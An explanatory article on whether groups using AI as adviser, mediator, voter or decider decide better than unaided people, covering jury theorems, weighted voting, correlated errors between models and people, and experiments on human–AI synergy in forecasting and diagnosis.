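# Whether AI-augmented collective decision-making improves on unaided human decisions

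## What is compared, and what counts as a better decision

Collective decision-making is AI-augmented when a group uses artificial intelligence (AI) systems in making a shared decision. The groups range from committees and company boards to national governments. The systems may advise members, mediate or summarise their discussions, or cast votes. Whether AI improves a group's decisions depends on what those decisions are compared with and the standard used to judge them.

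A collective decision is a choice made in a group's name, using some rule for combining its members' judgements or preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* adds that the decision is meant to bind every member, including those who voted against it. For example, a riverside town's council might have to decide whether to build a flood barrier that the town cannot pay for from its reserves and that would have to run through a row of occupied houses. The council can vote on it. It can deliberate first, with members and perhaps residents exchanging reasons in the hope that some will change their minds. Or it can delegate the question to a hydrologist or to river authority officials. Most councils do some of each, and the unaided decision is what the same people would have decided using their usual mix of these methods without AI.

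According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained the choice among voting rules as a trade-off. The closer a rule comes to unanimity, the smaller the risk that the others will impose a loss on any one member, but the longer it takes to reach agreement. Much of the appeal of AI is that it could shorten this process, for example when a council that wants to hear four hundred residents properly has to read four hundred submissions.

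### The roles an AI can take

AI's mildest role is adviser. The United Arab Emirates decided to make its National Artificial Intelligence System an advisory member of the cabinet and of all federal boards from January 2026, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. The system supplies analysis, while ministers keep the votes. In the town, a model might advise by giving each councillor an estimate of the flood risk.

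A summariser works on what people have already said. Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (2025) describes systems that transcribe a meeting, condense its arguments and assumptions into a structured form, and track who said what and how much agreement there was. A mediator also drafts statements meant to win wide agreement. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Tessler and colleagues built and tested with a large sample of people in the United Kingdom. Such mediators can process thousands of opinions, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that human attention still limits them, because participants must read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. It proposes using AI representatives, each of which states views or votes on behalf of one particular person.

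An AI can also hold its own seat without representing anyone. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave a board seat to a system named SKAI, which the fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes as a member with voting rights. SKAI works from the fund's regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it as one of eight members at the end of 2025, alongside the prime minister, who chairs the board.

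The system at the far end is the decider, whose output takes effect without a human looking at the case. *Germany* (2026), a study of that country's administrative law, dates fully automated administrative procedures at federal level to 2017. These need not involve AI in any interesting sense, since a program that applies fixed rules would qualify. An Austrian draft law would allow full automation much more broadly, because it amends the default code for nearly all administrative proceedings, from social assistance to building permits. The campaign group epicenter.works opposes the draft for that reason in *No human required*.

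A system's official title is a poor guide to its role. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the rank of minister to a chatbot named Diella and announced that it would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. That would make it a decider. But El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that Rama also said the government was not delegating final decisions to it. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that, about a year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency described the project as still in development, with the technical specifications barely written. Diella therefore did not yet have a clear role, even as an adviser.

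### Better than people, or better than either

Suppose people working alone score *H* on a task, an AI working alone scores *A*, and the two together score *C*. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two ways the combination can succeed: augmentation, where *C* is greater than *H*, and synergy, where *C* is greater than both *H* and *A*.

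Two results from the same experimental design show that augmentation can occur with or without synergy. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. The combination did 14 points better than people alone, which is augmentation, but 4 points worse than the AI alone, so there was no synergy. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. That is 9 points better than people alone, who were the better of the two, so there was both augmentation and synergy.

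If people are at least as good as the AI, the two baselines are the same. The verdicts can differ only if the AI is better, and they do whenever the combination performs better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. As AI systems improve, augmentation therefore tends to become easier to achieve and synergy harder, even if people get no worse at working with them. In chess, for example, Schneier (2025) recalls in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* that for some years after a computer first beat the best human player, a good player with a good computer could beat either alone, but that the best computer now wins. A chess player with a computer is still much better than one without. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, find augmentation but no synergy on average across recent experiments with generative AI.

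The right baseline depends on which alternatives are real. Where law or good sense keeps the final vote with people, the right question is whether AI improves on unaided human decisions, which is a question about augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this for cases where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. But if the council could adopt the model's flood estimate as it stands, and discussing the estimate makes it worse, then the discussion was a mistake on that point. A claim of "hybrid intelligence" may also be a claim of synergy. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) adopts a definition in which people and AI must achieve more together than either could separately.

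In the two tasks above, the "human alone" was one participant looking at one item. A council that debates, questions an engineer and then votes may already do better than its average member, so an AI has to improve on the council's unaided decision.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Both baselines require a score, and only part of the flood-barrier decision can be scored. The council's estimate of how likely the river is to overtop the present bank in the next twenty years can be scored against a ground truth, meaning a correct answer known at the time or later. One dry decade does not refute an estimate of 10%, but if a forecaster gives 10% for a great many rivers and a third of them flood, the forecaster's estimates are too low.

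The council must also decide who should pay for the barrier and whether it may pull down some people's homes to protect other people's. It could charge every household the same amount, charge by property value, or charge only those who live on the flood plain. A flood would test the forecast, but no later measurement could settle whether the families on the hill ought to have shared the cost. Schneier distinguishes fact-based decisions, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, from judgement-based ones, such as what immigration policy to have. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) likewise sets apart subjective decisions that lack a ground truth.

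Some answers to a value question can be better than others even if the question has no ground truth, in the sense that nobody can produce a correct answer to score decisions against. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, makes a modest version of this point, arguing that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust, and that few people will want to deny truth of that kind.

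The wording of a question doesn't always show whether it is about facts or values. "What level of flood risk is acceptable?" sounds like a question for engineers, but the answer depends largely on values. Whether a flat charge would push poor households into debt is largely a factual question, although it sounds political. The recommendation "build the barrier" involves both facts and values, so a model's excellent record on river levels doesn't show that it makes such recommendations well.

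### Accuracy, coherence, legitimacy

Accuracy is agreement with the ground truth, and it applies to the factual part. Coherence means that a set of judgements or decisions can all be held without contradiction, and it applies to both parts. A group's decisions can be incoherent even when each member's views are consistent. Suppose the council splits into three equal blocs, and the only possible sources of money are a tax and a loan. The first bloc wants the barrier funded by a tax, the second wants it funded by a loan, and the third wants no barrier and therefore neither tax nor loan. If the council decides each item by majority vote, the barrier passes but the tax and the loan both fail, so the council has decided to build the barrier and rejected both ways of paying for it.

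A decision is legitimate if those bound by it have reason to accept it, even if they disagree with it. The word also has a descriptive sense, in which a regime is legitimate if people believe it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this sense to the sociologist Max Weber and distinguishes it from a normative one, in which a regime's power must meet some benchmark of justification. A survey in which residents rate a procedure as fair is direct evidence of descriptive legitimacy. Using it as evidence of normative legitimacy requires a further argument, since people can trust a rigged procedure or distrust a sound one. Legitimacy is also a weaker requirement than justice. In John Rawls's view, which the same entry reports, an institution can be legitimate but unjust.

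A decision can meet any one of these standards and fail the other two. Suppose the council takes a correct flood estimate from a well-tested model, but then votes its way into the muddle over tax and loan, at a meeting it has hidden from the people whose houses stand in the way. Its decision is accurate but fails the other two standards. If a mayor instead bypasses the council and imposes a plan whose route, budget and rehousing all fit together, but which relies on a misread rainfall record, the decision is coherent but neither accurate nor legitimate.

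The remaining case is probably the most common in practice. The council gives notice, hears the residents and votes by its standing rules, but it gets the flood risk wrong and its finances do not add up. Most people would say that the decision stands until the council revises it. Philosophers have defended both the claim that an inconsistent decision can bind and the claim that a mistaken one can. Fabienne Peter, interviewed by Marshall in *Legitimacy and Epistemic Democracy*, holds that democratic legitimacy does not require collective rationality. Theories of democracy are more deeply divided over whether a mistaken decision can bind.

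### Right answers and fair procedures

Epistemic theories value democratic procedures at least partly because they tend to reach right answers. Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, describes the standard version, in which a correct decision exists independently of the procedure used to find it, and a democratic decision is legitimate at least in part because of the procedure's ability to find the correct one. Defenders appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority of independent, sincere and better-than-chance voters becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. They also appeal to the variety of information that a large public holds, such as residents' knowledge of which cellars flood first.

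Procedural theories base a decision's legitimacy on the fairness of the procedure that produced it. In their pure form, the outcome of a fair procedure is binding whatever it is. The reasoning starts from disagreement. Members of a town have different and defensible views of what is worth protecting, and Peter argues that respecting those views means letting the people who hold them take part in weighing the alternatives. It would not be enough for someone else to work out what was good for them and provide it.

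Estlund gives an argument against each position in its pure form. If only fairness mattered, the council could toss a coin between barrier and no barrier. This would treat residents equally, since none of them would have any influence on the outcome, and it would cost far less than an election. Hardly anyone would accept this, so people must expect a vote to reflect at least some intelligence. Correctness alone is not enough either. Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that those who know best ought to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The people under the expert's orders may reasonably doubt the expertise, even when it is genuine.

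His own position, epistemic proceduralism, draws on both sides. On this view, a democratic decision is binding because the procedure that produced it does better than chance, and does best among the procedures acceptable to all reasonable points of view. He compares it to trial by jury. A jailer may not release a convict merely because he privately thinks the verdict is wrong, and nobody may privately punish a defendant who was wrongly acquitted. But verdicts would lose this force if juries decided cases at random.

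Peter objects that any theory that assumes a correct answer will tend to treat lasting dissent as error, when dissent may reveal a badly understood problem. Her alternative drops this outside standard and asks for fairness in how people exchange knowledge as well as in how they vote. The objection seems stronger for the council's decision on the demolition than for its decision on the flood risk. Dissenters about the flood risk will eventually be proved right or wrong, but there is no such test for the demolition, so how well dissenters are heard matters most there.

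The value of an AI adviser also depends on the theory. Under an epistemic theory, a model that improves the council's flood estimate gives the council's decision more authority over residents. Under a purely procedural theory, the model adds no authority unless it changes who gets a hearing. Under Estlund's theory, it adds authority only if reasonable residents could accept a procedure that includes the model. Whether a good record could ever entitle such a system to the final say is a further question.

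## Why an AI can make a group more accurate, and when it cannot

When a question has a correct answer, a group can be more accurate than its members, because some of their mistakes cancel out. An AI can make the group more accurate still if it is right more often than the members, or if it is wrong on different cases. The gain also depends on how the group combines votes.

### Majority votes

The basic result is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. Defenders of epistemic democracy appeal to it. Suppose the town council votes by majority on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the river will overtop its bank this winter. The theorem has two conditions. Every member must have the same probability of being right, above one half (competence), and whether one member is right must not affect the probability that another is (independence). If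 both hold, the majority's probability of being right rises towards 1 as the council grows, counting only odd sizes to avoid ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

If three people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, because all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 44.1%. With nine such people the majority is right 90.1% of the time, and with twenty-five, 98.3%. Majority voting lowers accuracy when each person is right less than half the time. If three independent people are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

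If an independent AI that is right 90% of the time replaces one of the three people, the majority is right in 86.8% of cases. That is 8.4 points better than the three people, which is augmentation, but 3.2 points worse than the AI alone, so there is no synergy. In 4.9% of all cases, the two people are both right and outvote an AI that is wrong, but in 8.1% they are both wrong and outvote an AI that is right.

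The loss comes from giving equal votes to a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) describes how to weight the votes instead, using a result Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982. If votes are independent and each voter's probability *p* of being right is known, the most accurate rule weights each vote by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. A person at 70% gets a weight of 0.85, and the AI at 90% gets 2.20.

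When three people and the AI vote, any two people's votes have a combined weight of 1.69, which is too little to overrule the AI, but all three have a combined weight of 2.54, which is enough. The group therefore follows the AI unless all three people disagree with it. They overrule it correctly in 3.4% of cases and wrongly in 2.4%, so accuracy rises by one percentage point to 91.0%, which is a small synergy. If only two people voted with the AI, the best rule would be to always follow the AI, because their votes could not outweigh it.

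The more accurate the AI is, the more people it should take to overrule it. Once its accuracy passes about 92.7%, three people who are each 70% accurate should not overrule it even when they are unanimous, and at 99% overruling it takes six such people. Setting the weights also requires knowing each voter's accuracy. A council can estimate this from any past forecasts it has kept, but a short record gives poor estimates.

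### Averaging numerical estimates

The corresponding result for numerical estimates is the diversity prediction theorem. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, states that crowd error equals average error minus diversity. Crowd error is the squared difference between the group's average estimate and the truth. Average error is the mean squared difference between the members' estimates and the truth, and diversity is the mean squared difference between their estimates and the group's average.

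Suppose four councillors predict that the river will peak at 3, 5, 7 and 9 metres, and it peaks at 5. Their average is 6, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 4, 0, 4 and 16, which average 6. The squared distances from the group's average are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. Subtracting this 5 from the average individual error of 6 gives the crowd's squared error of 1.

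If all four councillors instead adopt a model's estimate of 7 metres, their average individual error falls from 6 to 4. But their diversity falls to zero, so the council's crowd error rises from 1 to 4.

The theorem does not show that more diversity is always better. If the councillor who said 9 had said 13, diversity would have risen from 5 to 14, but the average error would have risen from 6 to 18 and the crowd error from 1 to 4. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) calls the theorem trivial and misapplied. The theorem is indeed an algebraic identity that holds for any set of numbers, so a council cannot use it to decide whom to consult. It does show that a change can make every member more accurate and still make the group less accurate.

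### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

The 91.0% figure assumes that people are right 70% of the time even on the cases the AI gets wrong. They may do worse on those cases, because what misleads the AI, such as a faulty rain gauge, can mislead them too. Suppose their overall accuracy stays at 70%, but they are right on only 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong. The weighted vote is then right 90.0% of the time, which is no better than the AI alone. If they are right on only 40% of those cases, the vote's accuracy falls to 88.9%, which is worse than the AI alone but still far better than three people without it.

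A secret ballot does not remove this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that votes that have no effect on one another can still be correlated through common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking. If voters rely on the same evidence and it is sometimes misleading, even a very large electorate can be wrong. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors can reduce or even reverse the advantage of a majority vote.

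When everyone consults the same model, it strongly influences all their votes. If they all copy it, the group is only as accurate as the model, however many people vote. If each person alone is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three independent people is right 78.4% of the time, so copying a model that is right 90% of the time clearly helps them. With twenty-five independent people, the majority is right 98.3% of the time, and copying the model lowers that to 90%.

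Partial copying lowers the majority's accuracy almost as much. Suppose each of the twenty-five follows the model on a random half of the questions and uses their own judgement on the rest. Each member's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the majority's falls from 98.3% to about 90.6%. When the model is wrong, about half the members repeat its mistake and the others are right only 70% of the time, so about 35% of the votes are correct and the majority is nearly always wrong. A large group of such people could outvote the model's mistakes only if they followed it less than about 29% of the time. Real councillors are never fully independent to begin with, so their accuracy would fall by less. They might also follow the model mainly where they know least, which would be better than copying at random.

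In *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, Hong, Page and Riolo (2012) simulated agents that each used a few attributes to predict whether an outcome would be good or bad, then voted by majority. Majorities were less accurate when agents could copy more successful predictors than when they learned in isolation. The most accurate majorities came from agents that learned in isolation and earned more for being right when others were wrong, although these agents were individually the least accurate.

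### How alike the mistakes are

Consulting several models would restore some independence if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this on over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

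When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote cannot identify which one.

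AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting, though it is harder to judge how similar. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 yes-or-no questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure overstates how far the models share misconceptions, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, 0 or 1, which is the same for every model. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

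Spiro also tested whether people had started copying the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the community's forecasts moved towards what the models later predicted. But they also moved towards the truth, and after accounting for that, Spiro could not detect a separate influence from the models. The study is weak evidence about groups such as town councils, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled.

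Models seem to share fewer errors with people than with each other. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of three people were right on 62.5% of items and a model on 65.3%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models from different companies. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of specially trained models with the majority of 48 experts on 89 research pitches. The models were right on 56 and the experts on 37. Both were wrong on 20, close to the roughly 19 expected if their errors were independent.

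Such figures show the possible gain, but a group achieves it only if it can tell whom to believe in each case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports small gains from combining people with an AI. The gains were concentrated in three sets of tasks where the people and the AI were closer in accuracy, and in those sets they ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points.

### A second person to break ties

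A group can keep people's judgements independent of the AI's by collecting them separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a simple way to do this. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person makes the final judgement.

Let *H* be the accuracy of each person and *A* the accuracy of the AI. If all judgements are independent, the procedure is right with probability

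*HA* + *H*²(1 − *A*) + (1 − *H*)*AH*.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and both people are right. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong, but the AI and the second person are right. With *H* at 70% and *A* at 90%, the total is again 86.8%, because the procedure is a majority vote among two people and an AI, with voting stopped as soon as two votes agree.

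The tree's accuracy minus that of a three-person majority is 2*H*(1 − *H*)(*A* − *H*). If judgements are independent, the tree is therefore more accurate than the majority exactly when the AI is more accurate than one person. It also needs less human work. In the example, it averages 1.34 human judgements per case, compared with 2.42 for a three-person vote that stops once two people agree.

The tree beats the AI alone only if *A* is below *H*²/(*H*² + (1 − *H*)²), which is the probability that two people are right given that they agree. If each person is right 70% of the time, this limit is 84.5%, so the tree beats both the three people and the AI only if the AI's accuracy is between 70% and 84.5%. Correlation between the people's errors and the AI's shrinks this range and can eliminate it. If people's errors are highly correlated with each other but not with the AI's, the tree can beat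 three people even with an AI slightly less accurate than they are.

Berger and colleagues then applied the procedure to six existing datasets: two on skin cancer diagnosis, two on geopolitical forecasting, one on deepfake videos and one on criminal rearrest. The procedure was more accurate than a three-person majority in all six, by between 2.3 percentage points (rearrest) and 10.4 (one of the skin cancer sets), and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It was also more accurate than majorities of fifteen people, but in every dataset it was less accurate than the AI alone.

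These results come from recombining judgements that people had already made. In practice, a tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might judge differently. Participants in four of the datasets were recruited online, so the human baseline in those datasets was not expert.

The tree also lets a group choose which kind of mistake to risk. Most AI systems produce a probability, and someone has to set the threshold at which it counts as a yes. A council that fears a missed flood more than a false alarm could set a low threshold for flood warnings. At the lowest setting, the AI always votes yes, so a warning goes out if either person wants it, while at the highest the AI always votes no, so both people must want it.

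### When a person adds more than a second AI

If an AI is already available, a group could pair it with a person or with another AI. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when the person is the better choice. They call a person and an AI complementary if the pair is more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of AIs. This differs from synergy, where the pair is compared with a single AI.

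In their model, each judge gives every possible answer a score, and the scores tend to be higher for the correct answer. Let *h* be the strength of this tendency in a person and *m* its strength in an AI, measured against equally large random errors, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two judges' errors. The best way of combining a person and an AI has a strength *r* given by

*r*² = (*h*² + *m*² − 2*ρhm*) / (1 − *ρ*²).

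For two people, *r*² is 2*h*²/(1 + *ρ*), where *ρ* is now the correlation between people. The formula for two AIs is the same, with *m* in place of *h*. A person and an AI are complementary if their *r* is larger than both the *r* of two people and the *r* of two AIs.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated these correlations from 145 people and five image-recognition systems, which sorted 4,800 distorted pictures into sixteen categories. The correlations were about 0.33 between a person and an AI, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two AIs. With these values, the formulas give complementarity only if the AI's strength is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. If people's errors were uncorrelated with AIs' errors, the range would widen to about 0.5 to 2.4 times.

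Within that range, a judge who is worse than the others can still be the most useful addition, because they make different mistakes. An AI slightly weaker than a person may help that person more than a second person would, and a person slightly weaker than an AI may help more than a second AI. Outside the range, the difference in ability outweighs this benefit. As AI systems improve on a task, people who do not improve with them will eventually fall outside the range, unless they have information the AI lacks.

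Knowing how sure each judge is also helps, because a confident answer can then outweigh a hesitant one. On the most distorted pictures, combining human and AI answers alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the confidence of both raised this to 72.2%, and correcting for the typical mistakes of each raised it to 74.8%. The image-recognition systems are now old, but *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same approach to language models.

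### What the formulas leave out

All these results take the judgements as given, but a council usually talks before it votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that discussion makes votes less independent, because members come to share the same sources, but usually makes each member more competent. Advice from an AI can have both effects, and we cannot tell from the formulas which will be larger. The formulas also treat accuracy as fixed, but a model that predicted the river accurately for thirty years may fail once the climate or the riverbed changes.

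The most important limit is that every formula here needs a ground truth, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard a society has already constructed could supply one. If the town had agreed on a standard of fairness beforehand, members could be right or wrong about which charge meets it. But political questions often do not specify a standard. "Which charge is best?" could mean the charge most residents prefer or the one that does most for the town as a whole, and a voter could be right about one and wrong about the other.

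If the council has no agreed standard for who should pay, it cannot say that a councillor is right 70% of the time or a model 90%. It therefore cannot calculate how much weight to give each of them or check whether their errors are correlated. It also cannot treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Three councillors and a model may all favour a flat charge only because they care about the same things, and their agreement gives residents who would be worse off under the charge no reason to think their own view is mistaken.

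## Experiments on the accuracy of people and AI together

Vaccaro and colleagues report augmentation without synergy on average. This result comes from *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) that AI agents update as new papers appear. The October 26, 2026 run covers 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers, all on generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

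The experiments score people on different things, such as accuracy, speed or creative quality. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues divide the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. The result, after a small correction for small samples, is called Hedges' *g*. If people alone average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 20, a *g* of 0.5 means that people with AI average 70.

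The pooled *g* for augmentation is 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scores higher than about 70% of people without it. The *g* for synergy is −0.35, which would leave people with AI seven points behind the better of the two baselines on the same test.

| | 2024 study | October 2026 run |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, *g* (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
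| Synergy, *g* (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effects used for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Experiments used for synergy | 106 | 54 |

The 2024 study by Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which did not use generative AI. The two reviews share almost no experiments, so the second is close to an independent check on the first. Their intervals for synergy overlap, so the table does not show that people and AI have become worse at working together.

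The 2026 estimate for synergy rests on much less evidence than the one for augmentation, because 451 experiments compared people with and without AI but only 54 also tested the AI alone. Those 54 may not be typical. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. The augmentation estimate may be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, a pattern that can appear when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. However, a standard correction for missing studies did not change the estimate.

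Both averages are a poor guide to any one use of AI, because over 90% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments, not chance. Some combinations did far better than the average and others far worse. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The authors checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent from a different company found no wrong figures in another 30, but models from different companies can make the same mistakes. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models it covers are probably older than those in use in late 2026.

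### When people help and when they get in the way

How well the combination performs depends heavily on whether people or the AI are better alone. In the 2024 study, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In the 2026 run, augmentation was larger when the AI was the stronger of the two, which is unsurprising, since following even some of a better adviser's suggestions tends to help.

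Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But that judgement also gets harder as the gap in ability between the person and the AI grows. Suppose a person and an AI make independent errors, and when they disagree the person either keeps their own answer or switches to the AI's. In the hotel-review task, where people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, only the person would be right in about 15% of cases and only the AI in about 33%. To beat the AI, people would have to be at least 2.2 times as likely to keep a right answer as to keep a wrong one. If people were right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, they would have to be at least 3.9 times as likely.

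In the bird task, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%. To improve on their own score, people only had to be 1.6 times as likely to switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong as when they were right, which they can manage if they have some sense of which birds they find hard. In general, the required ratio is the odds that the better judge is right divided by the odds that the worse one is. So when AI systems improve and people don't, people need an increasingly fine sense of when to overrule them.

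A small part of the measured loss may come from using the higher of two scores, people alone or AI alone, as the baseline. An experiment with few participants measures each score with some error, so the higher of the two is slightly too high on average. This bias is largest when people and AI perform about equally well, so it cannot explain big losses where the AI performs much better.

Most collective decisions resemble the tasks on which combinations of people and AI have done worst. In a 2024 study, synergy was negative (−0.27) when people chose among fixed options, and positive but uncertain (0.19, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48) when they created something, such as a text or an image. In more than 95% of the systems in that study, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

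Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. In the 2026 run, both augmentation and synergy were greater when they handled different parts of a task. For a town council, this could mean accepting a model's flood estimate and discussing only the barrier's route and who should pay. Experiments with AI explanations also showed greater augmentation. However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features separately without correcting for the number of tests. The features also overlap, so an experiment that divided the work may have succeeded for another reason. The researchers treat these results as ideas to test in controlled experiments.

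### Whether people had a chance to learn

People can learn when to trust an adviser only if they find out whether its advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 study and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback. Such studies measure how well people use an AI that is new to them, and a committee that works with the same system for years may do better.

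Synergy was somewhat higher in conditions with feedback (0.12) than in those without it (−0.17), but the evidence for a difference is weak. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.69, and the data are only 2.4 times as likely if feedback affects synergy as if it doesn't.

The difference is clearer where the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a loss (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain (0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48), but this estimate is based on only 24 effects, and a small loss is still possible. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. A plausible interpretation is that an explanation makes an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right, and that people need to see results before they can tell good explanations from bad ones.

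None of the 74 papers compared feedback with no feedback in a randomised experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked twelve other features one at a time, and the direction of the result held each time. In three studies for which they had case-by-case data, participants learned to side with a better AI only when they had useful signals.

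Feedback is also scarce for the decisions that matter most here. A council may build only one flood barrier in a generation. It could practise on past cases, for example by comparing a model's estimates with recorded flood peaks on other rivers.

### Why pooling can work where advice does not

An adviser's answer helps only if the person recognises that it is better than their own. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors whose first diagnosis was wrong corrected it after AI advice between 35.4% and 47.2% of the time, depending on the doctor. In some of the uncorrected cases, the AI was presumably wrong too. Doctors also occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, but every doctor became more accurate overall, and the gains were largest for the rarest diseases.

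When judgements are pooled, nobody has to recognise which answer is better. Each person and each AI records a judgement without seeing the others, and a fixed rule combines them, often with weights that reflect past accuracy. The combined judgement therefore uses a person's knowledge even when they would have deferred to the AI, and it still benefits from a more accurate AI when a stubborn person would have overruled it.

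Pooling human and AI judgments can still fail to improve on the AI alone. The hybrid confirmation tree, which in effect gives people and AI equal votes, did not beat the AI in any of the six datasets it was tested on. The largest success so far comes from a study in which people and AI were closer in ability and the pooling rule gave them different weights.

### Doctors and language models

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues used 2,133 written medical cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosing cases. Each case describes a patient's symptoms, history and test results, and an expert panel had approved the correct diagnosis in advance. The cases came with 40,762 responses from 3,669 doctors, of whom 2,160 were still in training. The researchers gave the same cases to five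 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for the five most likely diagnoses.

The answers were free text, so a program matched them to a standard medical vocabulary, in which "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" count as the same diagnosis. Each diagnosis then got 1 point from every doctor or model that ranked it first, 1/2 from those that ranked it second, 1/3 from those that ranked it third, and so on, with each source's points multiplied by its weight. If all weights are 1, a diagnosis that a doctor ranks first and a model ranks second scores 1.5, which beats one that only the model ranks first. Each model had its own weight, but all doctors shared one because many had answered only a few cases. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

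A single doctor included the correct diagnosis in their list 51% of the time. The five models did so 46% to 66% of the time, and four of them beat the average doctor. Pooled, the five models outperformed 85% of the doctors. Pooling helped doctors even more, since the combined list of five doctors contained the correct diagnosis 78% of the time, well above the rate of any single model.

Adding a model to a group of doctors further improved the group's accuracy, and every model became more accurate when combined with one doctor. One doctor and one model together showed synergy, meaning they did better than either alone. Adding either of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. These results held in the five most common medical specialties.

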